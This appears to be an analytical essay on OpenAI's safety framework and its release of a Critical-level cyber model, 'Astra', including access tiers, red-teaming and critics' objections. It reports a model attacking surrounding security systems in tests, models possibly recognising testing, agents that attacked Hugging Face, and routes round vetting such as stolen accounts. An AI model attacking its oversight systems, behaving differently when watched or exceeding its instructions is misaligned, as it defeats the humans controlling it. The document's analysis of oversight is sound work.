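GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in any category. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model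 two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. The company planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, a less restricted configuration for verified defenders. The table shows how much of each kind of work Astra completed under the two configurations.

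| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised cyber red teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Proof-of-concept exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers could use many of the same skills. Daybreak Blue users still face limits. Even with their level of access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

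The two configurations use the same model, so the same capability evidence applies to both, but the safeguard evidence doesn't. A red team's failure to break the standard version is little evidence that Daybreak Blue's safeguards work, because an attacker there would do better to steal a defender's account or pass the vetting under a false identity. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue members to use stronger account security. A separate red team could test these protections by trying to gain access.

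Astra might also carry out an attack nobody had asked for, a risk that neither expert probing nor the usual red teaming is designed to measure. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that a model with no failures in these tests may still be unreliable in other settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. For these reasons, it also deployed monitors that can stop Astra if it appears to exceed its instructions.

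Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of this kind adds roughly 20% to the computing power required for its most capable training runs.

OpenAI made the decision while its framework was under revision. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. As of early October, OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewrite described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Astra's system card uses the 2025 definition of Critical.

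The 2025 framework leaves the safeguards for a Critical model to be specified later, and its detailed examples cover only High. OpenAI paused some work and strengthened its protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) summarises, but there is no published Critical standard that readers can use to check whether those measures were sufficient.

### Objections to the process

One objection is that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, says the new structure is clearer than the old one but still "underspecified". A forum copy of the analysis adds that the High threshold for cybersecurity sounds vague. It also objects that the threshold depends on automation, since a model could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work.

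A dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, shows why a framework's wording matters. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that outside experts claimed OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards its framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

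The framework supports both readings. Its list of safeguards for a High cyber model requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. But the adjacent description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, and a separate entry on autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by putting the condition in the requirement.

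OpenAI can reasonably reply that no single score captures whether a model would help someone cause thousands of deaths. Staff might also train models to stay just below a fixed score, or the test might become outdated. The company therefore combines indicative scores with a judgement based on all the evidence. This justifies some flexibility about the threshold, but OpenAI should still make clear which safeguards follow once a model has crossed it.

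Critics also object that OpenAI judges its own models. Leadership wants to launch products, appoints the advisory group (SAG) and can ignore its advice. The framework contains some checks. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, and can report violations. SAG may seek independent expert opinions, and the board committee can reverse a decision. OpenAI also commits to third-party testing when it decides that a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available.

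The objection is largely correct, because most of these checks are optional. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which must have been costly. But it did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when the pressure to act was unusually strong. A board committee that had to approve every Critical release, and published its reasons, would be a stronger check than one that can choose whether to intervene.

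The most serious objection to how OpenAI weighs the evidence is that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not state a required level of assurance. AI Lab Watch points this out and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm, so two advisory groups could reach opposite conclusions from the same reports and both claim to have followed the framework.

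The framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published one for the topical classifier, which it set to catch at least 95% of biology content, but none for the reasoning monitor or the system as a whole. An overall minimum would matter more, because a good classifier offers little protection if the next filter or the ban process fails.

A pass mark based on one estimate of total risk would suggest more precision than OpenAI has. Nobody knows how many serious attackers use its products, and the figure in the worked example above is invented. But OpenAI could still set standards for things it can measure, such as how many hours of expert attack a system must withstand, how quickly staff must fix a universal jailbreak and how often red teamers may evade bans. If it published these standards before seeing the results, outsiders could check the evidence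 against them.

The critics disagree with OpenAI about how much is at stake. The forum copy of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models offered through an API, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is more convincing for cyberattacks, which often begin with minor intrusions, than for biology, where the first visible misuse could be an outbreak. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that are felt immediately or that nobody can stop once they begin, so withdrawing the model after the first incident would often be too late.
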